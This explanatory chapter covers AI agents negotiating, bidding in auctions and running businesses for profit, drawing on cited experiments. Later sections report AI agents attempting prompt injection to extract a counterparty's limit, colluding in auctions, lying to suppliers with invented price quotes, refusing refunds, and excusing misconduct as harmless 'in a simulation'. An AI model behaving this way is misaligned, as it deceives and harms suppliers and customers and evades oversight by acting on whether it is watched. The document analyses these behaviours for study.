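### Deals worse than none

Project Deal's agents made few obvious mistakes, but other experiments have produced many deals that one side should have refused. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over real products, from electronics to houses. They told buyers to get the lowest price within a budget and sellers to maximise profit without going below the wholesale cost. In some trials they set the budget at 80% of that cost, so no price suited both sides. If the cost is $100 and the budget is $80, a deal at $90 loses the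 seller $10 and puts the buyer $10 over budget, so both agents should refuse it.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba and one of the weakest tested, exceeded its buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. OpenAI's o3, the strongest negotiator overall, did so in 2.7% and 0.5% of cases, respectively. Weak buyers in low-budget trials were also prone to deadlock, in which they kept asking for a discount long after the seller had named its lowest price.

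Generous budgets caused a different problem. When the budget was 20% above the list price, some buyers paid more than the list price. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer disclosed it, although the prompt told buyers not to do so unless necessary. Even when they did not overpay, buyers with larger budgets tended to accept any price within the limit, although their instructions were to pay as little as possible. Their average discounts were up to nine percentage points smaller than those of buyers with tight budgets.

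The sellers' results show the same trade-off as the desk example. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate per sale but closed few deals, while GPT-3.5 closed many at low margins. GPT-4.1 balanced the two and made about 13 times GPT-3.5's total profit. A developer who compared only margins or only the number of deals would not have picked the most profitable seller.

Zhu and colleagues also measured the cost of having a weaker agent. When DeepSeek-R1 represented the seller, buyers represented by GPT-3.5 paid about 2% more than buyers represented by DeepSeek-R1. The products in this comparison included real estate and cost an average of $1.4 million, so the difference was about $30,000.

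### A benchmark for rational bargaining

All the models in that experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested newer ones on a problem in which the agents negotiate a quantity as well as a payment. A manufacturer makes a product for $30 a unit, and a retailer sells it for $60. Only the retailer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. If they agree on q units for a total payment of T, their expected profits are

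retailer: 60 × expected sales − T

manufacturer: T − 30q

The payment cancels out of the two sides' combined profit, as the price of the desk did, but the quantity ordered still affects it. When average demand is 80, an order of 80 units yields a combined profit of about $2,160, while an order of 60 yields about $1,795. The smaller order reduces the combined profit by about $365, however well either agent negotiates the payment.

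Liang and Xu compared the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes its best move given its beliefs about the other and revises those beliefs logically after every offer. Negotiators who followed it would agree after 1.25 rounds on average. In 2,160 negotiations in which nine models each bargained with a copy of themselves, the agents took 2.98 rounds, but they agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gain. The experiment also assumed that each round of delay shrinks the gain. With that penalty, the agents kept 66% of the possible gain, compared with 96% in the equilibrium. The penalty is probably harsher than most real ones, since a round between two agents takes seconds.

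Both sides had instructions in their prompts to reject any contract with a negative expected profit, but they still made 138 such contracts. Economists call these contracts individually irrational because one party would have done better with no deal. In 109 of them the retailer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from sales, and in the other 29 the manufacturer accepted less than its costs.

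| Group of models | Share of contracts that lost money for one side |
|---|---|
| Most capable (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max) | 0.0% |
| Middle (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B) | 0.6% |
| Older (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B) | 19.2% |

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models that don't reason step by step before answering, made nearly all of the unprofitable deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does reason step by step, had a rate of 2.9%. These losses therefore look like a problem of older or cheaper models, and a firm that still uses one can have ordinary software check the profit before the agent signs.

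Capability was a much poorer guide to who got the larger share. When each model negotiated with itself, the buyer kept an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Qwen3-Max, one of the most capable models in the test, kept only 27% of the gain when selling to other companies' models. The better model did get its principal better prices in Project Deal, but that experiment compared two models from the same company. Liang and Xu found the same pattern within OpenAI's range, whether the stronger model was buying or selling.

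The models also split the gain more evenly than the theory predicts. When delay hurt the buyer much more than the seller, the buyer's predicted share was about 13%, but buyers got 40%. When delay hurt the seller more, buyers got 71% instead of the predicted 91%. The models had instructions to make money but no training on the game. Reinforcement learning on profit would probably push them away from even splits and toward whatever share they could get the other side to accept.

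### A limit to know and to hide

An agent needs to know its principal's reservation price to maximise surplus. Its reward is the difference between that price and the price agreed, and it walks away from any deal that would make the difference negative. The reservation price is also the most useful thing the other side could learn. A seller who knows that the buyer would pay $100 for the desk can insist on $99 and leave the buyer $1 of the $60 gain.

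Agents don't always keep their spending limit secret. In one of Project Deal's all-Opus markets, the cowboy agent announced that it had up to $100 to spend on a bicycle. It then bought a folding bicycle for $65, down from the seller's opening price of $75. Other agents may try to discover the limit. 凤凰网科技 reports that in more than 180,000 negotiations run by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, one agent tried to extract private information through prompt injection, planting instructions in a message for the other model to follow. Rewarding agents for surplus favours bluffing as well as secrecy, and agents told to maximise profit have lied to suppliers.

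A principal could try to protect the limit by never stating it to the agent. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested this with an agent that shopped for headphones. In some conversations, they gave the agent a budget between $50 and $500 and told it to keep the number strictly confidential. In the others, they gave it only a verbal persona, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or an audiophile with an expensive listening room, and privately assigned each persona a willingness to pay. Another agent then read the conversation with the seller and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

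| Assigned willingness to pay | Average estimate, verbal persona | Average estimate, confidential number |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $222 |

When the agent was given a persona, the estimate rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar of assigned willingness to pay, compared with only 21 cents when it was given a confidential number. The agent with a persona therefore revealed far more about its willingness to pay, even though it had no number to disclose.

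The information came mainly from how the agent shopped. The student's agent asked whether a better pair was worth another $40, while the audiophile's asked about lossless sound and didn't object to the price. When Alavi and Nozari removed every mention of occupation, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations, the estimate still rose by 93 cents per dollar. Telling the agent not to reveal the principal's identity would therefore do little to hide the limit, because the agent reveals it by representing the principal well.

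The experiment measured how much information leaked, but not how much money the leak would cost the buyer. The seller worked from a fixed price list with a discount of at most 10%, so it couldn't raise its prices for the audiophile. The researchers also chose each persona's willingness to pay, and a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played the buyer, the seller and the estimator. The close match may partly show that the model shares the researchers' assumptions about what students and audiophiles spend. A real student who had saved $300 for headphones might be taken for someone who would pay only $90, and would benefit from the mistake.

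Giving the agent only a number hides the limit better, but then the agent has no information about what the principal likes and is more likely to buy the wrong thing. Alavi and Nozari suggest having an intermediary turn the persona into a generic request before it reaches the agent that talks to the seller, changing the persona between sessions, or pooling many buyers so that a seller can't link a conversation to a person. All three reduce personalisation somewhat. The leak matters most where sellers can set a price for each buyer, and little where everyone pays the same posted price. None of these measures would hide the limit from a platform that runs the buyer's agent and stores its instructions.

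## Bidding agents in auctions

A negotiating agent has to hide the most its principal would pay, because a seller who learns that limit can charge it. Some auctions remove the need for secrecy by setting the winner's price from other people's bids, so an agent can bid its principal's limit without raising the price. An agent that maximises surplus should do well in such an auction if the limit it bids is right.

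### Three formats and a proof

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises in steps, and bidders decide at each step whether to stay or leave for good. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the last rival left. If everyone stays until the price reaches their value, the result is the same as in a second-price auction.

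In a second-price auction, the highest rival bid sets the price, as the random draw did in the procedure of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, so the same argument shows that a bidder should bid v, the item's value to them. Bidding above v only adds wins at prices above v, and bidding below v only gives up wins at prices below v. Bidding v is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that no other bid does better, whatever the rivals bid.

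In a first-price auction, a bid of v never gains anything, because the winner pays all of it. The bidder has to bid less, and how much less depends on the rivals. Suppose there are three bidders, their values are equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, and the two rivals bid two-thirds of their values. A bid of b then beats both with a probability proportional to b² (for bids up to the rivals' maximum), so the average gain is proportional to

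b²(v − b)

The expected payoff is highest at b = 2v/3, so an agent's best reply to rivals who bid two-thirds of their values is to do the same. With n bidders, the fraction is (n − 1)/n. An agent in a first-price auction therefore needs a good model of its rivals, while an agent in a second-price auction only needs to know its own value, v.

### A correct bid on a wrong value

The proof takes the bidder's value, v, as given. Suppose a lamp is worth $100 to the principal, but the agent estimates $120 and bids that amount, as the theory recommends. A rival bids $110. The agent wins, pays $110 and leaves its principal $10 worse off, although its own records show a gain of $10. If the agent had estimated $90 and the rival had bid $95, the principal would have missed a gain of $5, and the records would show a sensible decision not to buy.

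A small error costs little on average, as it did with a random price. If the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $200, overestimating by $20 reduces the average gain from $25 to $24.

Errors can cost much more when several agents share them. Suppose three people each value the lamp at $100, and their agents all run on a model that overestimates its value to them by $20. All three agents bid $120, so the second-highest bid, which sets the price, is also $120, and the winner's principal loses $20. If only one agent had made the error, it would have won and paid its rivals' bid of $100, and its principal would have lost nothing.

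### The winner's curse

Some goods are worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows how much. A pallet of returned electronics, for example, will fetch about the same resale price whoever buys it. Each bidder estimates the value, and the one with the highest estimate tends to win. That estimate is probably too high, even if every bidder's estimate is right on average. This is called the winner's curse. It resembles the optimizer's curse, with competing bidders in place of competing products.

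If each error is equally likely to be anywhere from −$20 to $20, the highest of n estimates exceeds the true value by an average of

$20 × (n − 1)/(n + 1)

Suppose an item is worth the same to every bidder, and each bidder's estimate of that value is independently off by a random amount, with any error up to $20 in either direction equally likely. The highest estimate is then too high by an average of $12 with four bidders and $15 with seven. Second-price rules only partly solve the problem. If seven bidders all bid their raw estimates, the winner pays the second-highest estimate and loses $10 on average. A bidder therefore has to estimate what the item is likely to be worth given that everyone else's estimate was lower.

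*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports on auctions of this kind with errors of up to $20 in either direction. Every bidder was a copy of GPT-4o instructed to maximise expected profit.

| Bidders | Winner's average profit, first-price | Profitable wins, first-price | Winner's average profit, second-price | Profitable wins, second-price |
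|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −$2.54 | 24% | $1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −$4.40 | 6% | $0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −$5.46 | 4% | −$2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −$5.55 | 0% | −$2.83 | 12% |

GPT-4o allowed for the winner's curse to some extent, but not enough to avoid losing money. Bidding its raw estimates in the first-price auctions would have lost $12 to $15. People also lost money in a 1986 experiment by John Kagel and Dan Levin, about $1.68 per win with four bidders and $3.68 with seven. GPT-4o was clearly told to maximise profit, so its losses came from poor inference about the value and not from a badly chosen objective.

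### Language models and laboratory bidders

Shah and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether language models make the same mistakes as people, so that designers could test auction rules on models first. The figures here come from a September 2026 revision of the study, which compares five models with decades of human experiments in seven settings. In each auction, three copies of a model bid against each other. The human figures were reconstructed from published summaries because the original bids are rarely available.

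When bidders knew their own values, the researchers could calculate the right bid exactly. The table shows how far bids were from it on average, as a percentage of the average right bid.

| Bidder | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% |

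GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini did worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, as people do, but their errors were often in a different direction. In second-price auctions, about 67% of human bids were above the bidder's value and 6% were below it. Of GPT-4o's inaccurate bids, 81% were too low, as were all of Gemini's. A principal can find purchases made at a loss through overbidding in the accounts, but not purchases missed through underbidding.

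GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model in the comparison, bid almost perfectly when it was given a value, but still made substantial errors when the value was uncertain and the same for every bidder. This suggests that better reasoning has largely solved bidding in simple auctions, but not working out what something is worth.

The models also responded to rules about timing. In 19 of 30 simulated eBay auctions with a fixed deadline, the winner placed the decisive bid in the last scheduled period. When late bids extended the auction, this happened in 2 of 30. People also bid at the last minute more often on eBay than in early Amazon auctions, which had extensions.

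### Changing the interface

People bid more accurately in a clock auction than in the equivalent sealed-bid auction. In the settings where Shah and colleagues could compare the two, people's error fell from 9.3% to 3.5% and GPT-4o's from 10.7% to 0.8%.

The economist Shengwu Li proposed an explanation in 2017. A bidder who values the item at $40 and sees a clock price of $30 gets nothing by leaving, and can't do worse by staying as long as they leave at $40. The bidder can see this without considering what anyone else might do. With a sealed bid, the same bidder has to compare outcomes for every possible rival bid.

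In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested how much such changes help AI agents. Three bidders had private values between $0 and $49, and every auction used an underlying second-price rule. The table shows how far the average bid was from the bidder's value.

| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
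| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

The models wrote a short plan before each bid. In the sealed-bid auction, they most often planned to bid a little below value to keep a profit margin. This is sound in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest rival bid, so bidding below value risks losing the item without increasing the margin.

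Telling the models that their bid determined whether they won, but not what they paid, also reduced the average absolute error from $3.20 to $1.95. Explaining the possible outcomes reduced it to $1.29. These results are promising but not certain, because both effects narrowly miss the usual 5% significance threshold after correction for all twenty wordings in the study. Some other advice didn't help. A prompt to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that mentioned it from 2% to 43%, but the error barely changed, from $3.24 to $3.07. A prompt to think about what opponents would do increased the error from $3.16 to $3.93.

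A principal couldn't have identified the better bidders from their explanations. None of the 600 plans written after the first helpful explanation repeated its point, although the bids had improved.

The newer models that Zhu and colleagues tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, had an average error of 3 cents under the standard description. When the researchers instead described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70, because it often worked out the correct strategy for a first-price auction and applied it to this one. GPT-5 was unaffected. An agent can therefore bid well on one site and badly on another that words the same rule differently.

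### How much a bidding error costs

These errors reduce profit less than their size suggests. If a bidder with a value of $40 underbids by $5.30, Gemma's average, against two rivals who bid their true values, its chance of winning falls from 67% to 50%, but its average profit falls only from about $8.90 to $8.50. Most of the lost auctions would have brought a small gain, because the higher rival bid was close to $40. Training on profit alone would therefore give the agent little incentive to correct the habit, even though its principal loses an additional one auction in six.

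Profit also does little to distinguish sellers' strategies. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compares how models and people set a reserve price, the lowest bid a seller will accept, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4o's reserve averaged 16 and people's averaged 27, but they earned almost the same profit per round, 33.0 and 32.8 respectively.

All the bidding experiments used induced values, meaning that the experimenter gave the agent a value or a noisy signal of one. They can therefore show that a model bids $40 when its prompt gives a value of $40, but not that it could find out what a lamp is worth to a particular person. In the hotel study, models valued a refundable booking at several times what guests would pay, and these errors were proportionally far larger than most of the bidding errors.

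Assigned values also leave out how much a principal minds losing the auction. Shah and colleagues note that all their bidders had the same motive and that attitudes to risk didn't vary. Minding a loss more doesn't change the right bid in a second-price auction with a known value. But in a first-price auction, a bidder who badly wants to avoid losing would sensibly bid more than two-thirds of the item's value, accepting a smaller profit for a better chance of winning.

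### Autobidders

The proof also assumes that each auction is independent of the others. Advertisers enter thousands of auctions a day, often for ad space on a page as it loads, and pay for all of them from the same budget. They therefore use autobidders, software that bids for them under a budget or a return target. The platform that runs the auctions often supplies this software.

Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria*, describe the usual model. If τ is the return target, the autobidder tries to

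maximise the total value of the slots it wins, subject to τ × total payments ≤ total value

With a target of τ = 2, the autobidder must get at least $2 of value per dollar spent, on average. It bids each value multiplied by the same factor, which it sets as high as the target allows.

This objective differs from surplus because spending matters only through the limit on it. An autobidder that has met its target will therefore pay almost anything for a little extra value, and it can use the savings from a bargain in one auction to overpay in another. Suppose there are two slots and two advertisers, A and B, both with τ = 1. The first slot is worth $100 to A and nothing to B. The second is worth $1 to A and $100 to B.

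If both advertisers bid their values, each wins the slot that suits it. If they use autobidders, A gets the first slot for free, so it can spend up to $101 on the second. Its autobidder multiplies its values by 150 and bids $150 for the second slot, which is worth $1 to A. B's autobidder bids $100. A wins both slots and pays $100 for $101 of value, which meets its target. B can't outbid A because it would have to pay $150 for a slot worth $100 to it.

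| | Both maximise surplus | Both use autobidders |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the second slot | B, for $1 | A, for $100 |
| Total value of the slots to their winners | $200 | $101 |
| A's surplus | $100 | $1 |
| B's surplus | $99 | $0 |
| Platform's revenue | $1 | $100 |

A's autobidder followed its instructions and raised the total value A received from $100 to $101. In a report that showed only this figure, the change would look like an improvement. But A lost $99 of surplus, B lost everything, and the platform gained $99.

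In 2019 Gagan Aggarwal, Ashwinkumar Badanidiyuru and Aranyak Mehta proved that in any equilibrium of second-price auctions with autobidders, where no autobidder can do better by changing its bids, the slots produce at least half the greatest possible welfare. The example comes close to that limit, with $101 out of $200. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium even slightly better than the worst one is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large market. These results describe worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller.

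A could protect itself by setting a target of 2, since $101 of value would then not justify spending $100. The platform could also help if it had rough estimates of A's values. One approach that Anagnostides and colleagues analyse uses such estimates as minimum prices. Making A pay $50 for the first slot would halve its bargain there, leaving too little to cover the second slot. That slot would go to B, restoring the full $200 of value. Another approach adds a bonus to the bids of advertisers who value a slot more. *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* (2021) proves that bonuses of strength c raise the guarantee from a half to (c + 1)/(c + 2), or two-thirds when c = 1.

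### Liquid welfare

The example had no budgets, so total value was an adequate measure of welfare. The general theorem uses liquid welfare, which Dobzinski and Paes Leme (2013), in *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets*, define as

sum over bidders of min(value received, budget)

A bidder who values a slot at $2,000 but has only $300 adds $300 to the total. This total is the most a seller who knew every bidder's value and budget could charge for the allocation.

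Dobzinski and Paes Leme chose liquid welfare because budgets make ordinary welfare almost impossible to guarantee. Suppose two bidders have $100 each, and an item is worth $150 to one and $10,000 to the other. Neither can pay more than $100, so the bidder with the lower value could imitate the other's bid at no extra cost. With n bidders, no auction in which honesty is optimal can guarantee more than 1/n of the greatest total value, and giving the item away by lottery already achieves that. Economists had therefore turned to Pareto efficiency, which requires only that no one could be made better off without making someone else worse off. But an outcome is either Pareto efficient or not, so this standard can't measure how close an auction came. Liquid welfare can be calculated for every outcome, and two auctions guarantee at least half the maximum.

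Liquid welfare can't register some losses because it counts a bidder's value only up to its budget. Suppose a small theatre with $300 left in its budget would gain $2,000 from a slot, while a restaurant chain with plenty of money would gain $400. Liquid welfare is $300 if the theatre gets the slot and $400 if the chain does. Moving the slot from the theatre to the chain therefore destroys $1,600 of value but raises liquid welfare by $100. *Improved Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (2014) makes the general point that bidders with high values and small budgets can contribute little to liquid welfare.

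For individuals, the cap adds to the existing bias of willingness to pay toward the rich, which distributional weights are meant to correct. Dobzinski and Paes Leme reject the measure for hospital beds and access to doctors, where they call favouring people by ability to pay "morally repugnant". They defend it for markets such as internet advertising, where the designer wants both efficiency and revenue and has reason to attract bidders with money.

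That defence is reasonable for commercial advertisers, who can often raise a budget that is too low. But liquid welfare does not measure the advertisers' gain. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024) notes that it equals the platform's revenue when each advertiser's budget or return target is binding. In the two-slot example, A's target was nearly binding, and $100 of the $101 in welfare went to the platform. When bidders have budgets, the theorem's guarantee of one-half also does not hold relative to the best randomised allocation. According to *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* (2023), the loss by that measure can grow with the number of bidders.

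### Learning to bid low

An autobidder in the standard model follows a fixed rule, but bidders that learn from their own profits can settle on a pattern that nobody designed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two bidders who each valued an item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The bidders used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the software keeps a running score for each possible bid. It usually chooses the highest-scoring bid, occasionally tries another, and then updates the score of the bid it used. The bidders kept no record of each other's bids and couldn't communicate.

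After a million auctions in each of 1,000 simulations, the bidders in second-price auctions had settled on 0.95, the competitive result. In first-price auctions they paid an average of 0.24, so each bidder's average profit per auction was about 0.38, compared with 0.025 at the competitive price. The monetary reward worked well for the bidders, at the seller's expense.

The low bids persist in first-price auctions because bidders that raise their bids tend to drift back down. Suppose both bid 0.20, each winning half the time for an average profit of 0.40. One tries 0.25 and now wins every time, for a profit of 0.75. The other starts losing, experiments and may also settle on 0.25, where each earns only 0.375. Both still have a good score for 0.20 from earlier, so they tend to return to it. A winning bidder in a first-price auction also earns more by lowering its bid, as long as it still wins.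 In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid doesn't affect the price, so it gains nothing by bidding lower. When Banchio and Skrzypacz started second-price bidders at 0.40 and made them experiment enough, the bids rose back to competitive levels.

The problem largely disappeared when the researchers told first-price bidders the lowest bid that would have won. The software could then update the score of every possible bid after each auction. Once a rival moved from 0.20 to 0.25, the score for 0.20 fell sharply instead of staying high. Bids rose close to the competitive level. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its display advertising auctions to first-price rules.

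The result depends on the set-up. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) points out that the evidence comes from specific versions of Q-learning with identical bidders. The simulated bidders' values were also constant, whereas a real advertiser's value changes with every visitor to a page. Adding a third bidder raised the seller's revenue but didn't restore full competition.

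Disclosure may also work less well on language models. It worked on Q-learning because it rewarded whatever bids would have won the last auction, which made the software shortsighted. A language model that can reason about repeated bidding might use the same information to predict that outbidding a rival today will raise both their bids tomorrow. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) set up this situation by giving two language-model bidders with equal values the lowest bid that would have won after each first-price auction.

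Language models can also lower a seller's revenue just by bidding alike. Suppose two bidders each bid $40 or $60 with equal probability. If they choose independently, at least one bids $60 three times out of four, and the seller in a first-price auction receives $55 on average. If they always choose the same bid, the average falls to $50. Each bidder still bids each amount half the time, so an investigator who checks each bidder separately would find nothing wrong. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes this effect among agents that different firms deploy on the same model, and reproduces it with real language models that never exchange messages. The supplier of the shared model determines how closely the bids move together and may be the one that profits.

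Pressure to make money can lead agents to coordinate more deliberately. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language models played both buyers and sellers. The sellers colluded more when they could talk to each other, and they colluded sooner when pressed for higher profits.

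## Agents told to maximise profit

Profit is a fairly good proxy for what most sellers want. But a seller's agent also deals with suppliers, customers and rivals, and their welfare affects its profit only through what they pay, charge or refuse. Economists have worked out the conditions under which these effects are enough to make profit-seeking good for the others too. In most experiments with profit-seeking agents, at least one of these conditions fails.

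### When profit tracks the good of others

Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved the modern version of the first welfare theorem in 1951. If everyone trades at market prices that no single person or firm can influence, and everything people care about has a price, the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody can gain without someone else losing. For this to hold in practice, a firm must face competition and pay for any harm it does, its buyers must know what they are getting, and someone must enforce its contracts.

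Suppose a drink costs $1 to supply, and three people value it at $4, $3 and $2. Competition among many sellers pushes the price down to about $1, all three people buy, and together they gain $6. A seller without competitors makes the most profit by charging $3. It sells two drinks and makes $4, the first buyer gains $1, and the third person goes without. Profit has risen from nothing to $4, but the total gain to buyers and seller has fallen from $6 to $5. To sell the third drink, the seller would have to cut the price to $2 for everyone, which would add $1 of profit from the new buyer but lose $2 on the other two.

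The other conditions fail in similar ways. If a fourth person would get only 50 cents' worth of enjoyment from the drink, and the seller misleads them into paying $3, the seller makes another $2 and the buyer loses $2.50. If each bottle leaves the neighbours with 60 cents' worth of litter, that harm isn't subtracted from the seller's profit. And if nobody enforces contracts, the seller profits most by taking the $3 and delivering nothing.

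When all four conditions hold, a firm can profit only by making something worth more to its buyers than the resources it uses are worth to anyone else. This is a strong argument for profit as an objective, but the theorem doesn't cover distribution. An efficient market can still leave poor people with very little, for the same reasons that willingness to pay is a biased measure across people.

### Lies to suppliers in Vending-Bench 2

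In Vending-Bench 2, an agent has $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to raise its bank balance. According to Andon Labs, the agent finds suppliers on the internet, orders by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. It pays a $2 daily fee, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Sales depend on the price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the terms, others go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds.

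Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported results for three new models, averaged over six runs each. The table also includes two earlier models for comparison.

| Model | Average final balance | Lied to suppliers | Other conduct noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No | None |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | Kept goods it was never charged for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
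| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | Joined or proposed cartels when it had rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | Hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | Refused refunds |

All the models are far from the best possible result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, four times as much as Astra. The balance doesn't include the cost of running the model. A year of the simulation costs $810 with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so deducting these costs would reduce Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol from $1,087 to $381.

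Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts for months, though that relationship had lasted only about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 per soda and asked for $1.00, but the supplier refused. It then told a competing supplier that it already paid $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price.

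Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler that charged $2.55 to match a price of $2.45. Two steps later, it told another supplier that it was already getting $2.45. GPT-6 Sol also invented a rival quote, and was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers.

A false quote mostly moves money from the supplier to the agent, as any successful haggling does, so on its own it does less damage than selling goods that should have been withdrawn. The lasting harm is to other buyers, because once suppliers learn that agents invent quotes, a firm with a real offer of $1.00 can no longer use it to get a better price.

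### Whether misconduct pays

Astra's result shows that an agent can rank first without lying, but not that lying is unprofitable, because Astra may simply be better at running a vending machine. Comparisons within the Claude family are just as hard to interpret. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than the Claude models before it but made less money. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Fable 5 had gone back to deceptive bargaining and also made less than Opus 4.7.

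The gain from lying is clearer in a single negotiation. Opus 5.5 lied about the $1.00 soda on day 6. If the new price had lasted all year and the machine had sold ten sodas a day, the lie would have been worth about $1,250, or 14% of the model's average final balance. No supplier checked the claim, and in the simulation, lying to one supplier did not hurt the model's reputation with the next.

Refusing refunds, by contrast, seems to add very little to profit. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and are scored individually. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 over six arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. The difference is about $108 a game, and final balances run to thousands of dollars. In one game, Opus 5 had reasoned that ignoring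 refund emails would save money and effort because there was no clear penalty.

It was right about the penalty. The agents could report problems to a "management" address, but every message got the same automatic reply and nobody ever intervened. The arena therefore lacks the enforcement that the welfare theorem depends on, and the results apply most directly to agents that work where nobody checks. A company that audits its suppliers' invoices and handles complaints might see far less of this behaviour.

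To find out whether misconduct pays, researchers would need to compare runs of the same model. They could run Opus 5.5 with its normal prompt and again with an added sentence that forbids false statements, then compare the balances. If the run with the ban earned about the same, a company could forbid lies at no cost. If it earned $1,000 less, training on the balance would tend to make the model lie more, because each successful lie raises the score.

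### Models that recognise the test

An agent that knows its customers are software may behave differently from one that believes they are people. Claude Fable 5 often wrote that it was in a simulation and used this as an excuse, in one case reasoning that it could skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". It called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as market stabilisation.

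Andon Labs tried to get Fable 5 to commit insurance fraud and failed, though the model lied and colluded freely. The company cautiously suggests that the model's limits may depend on how easy an act is to detect rather than how much harm it does. If so, the profit objective is most dangerous for the kinds of misconduct that are hardest to detect. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from one model in one simulation.

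Recognising the benchmark can also lower a model's score. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, describes Claude Fable 5.2 recalling the benchmark's paper, including that each product had a reference price and a price elasticity. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished 12th. Some of its suspicion was correct, since suppliers in the benchmark may cheat, according to the benchmark's own description.

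A model that recognises a simulation may lie more because it thinks nobody is hurt, or behave better because it thinks someone is watching, so the results may overstate or understate misconduct. Experiments with real money provide a partial check. In those experiments, some agents have billed real strangers for work the agents never did.

### Training on sales

The Vending-Bench agents were only told to make money, whereas *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models on sales success. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote competing pitches for a product from its description, and simulated customers chose between the pitches. The training made the models more likely to write the kind of pitch that won. Sales rose by 6.3%, and deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%, even though the prompt told the models to stay truthful.

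Both figures are relative changes, so they don't mean one pitch in seven became a lie. The customers were language models too, and they saw only the pitch. They couldn't try the product, send it back or warn anyone, so a false claim that persuaded them carried no penalty. Training on sales after returns, or on repeat purchases, might have taught the models something different. The experiment is still the most direct evidence that a money-like reward can teach deception that the prompt forbids, because the researchers could compare the same models before and after training.

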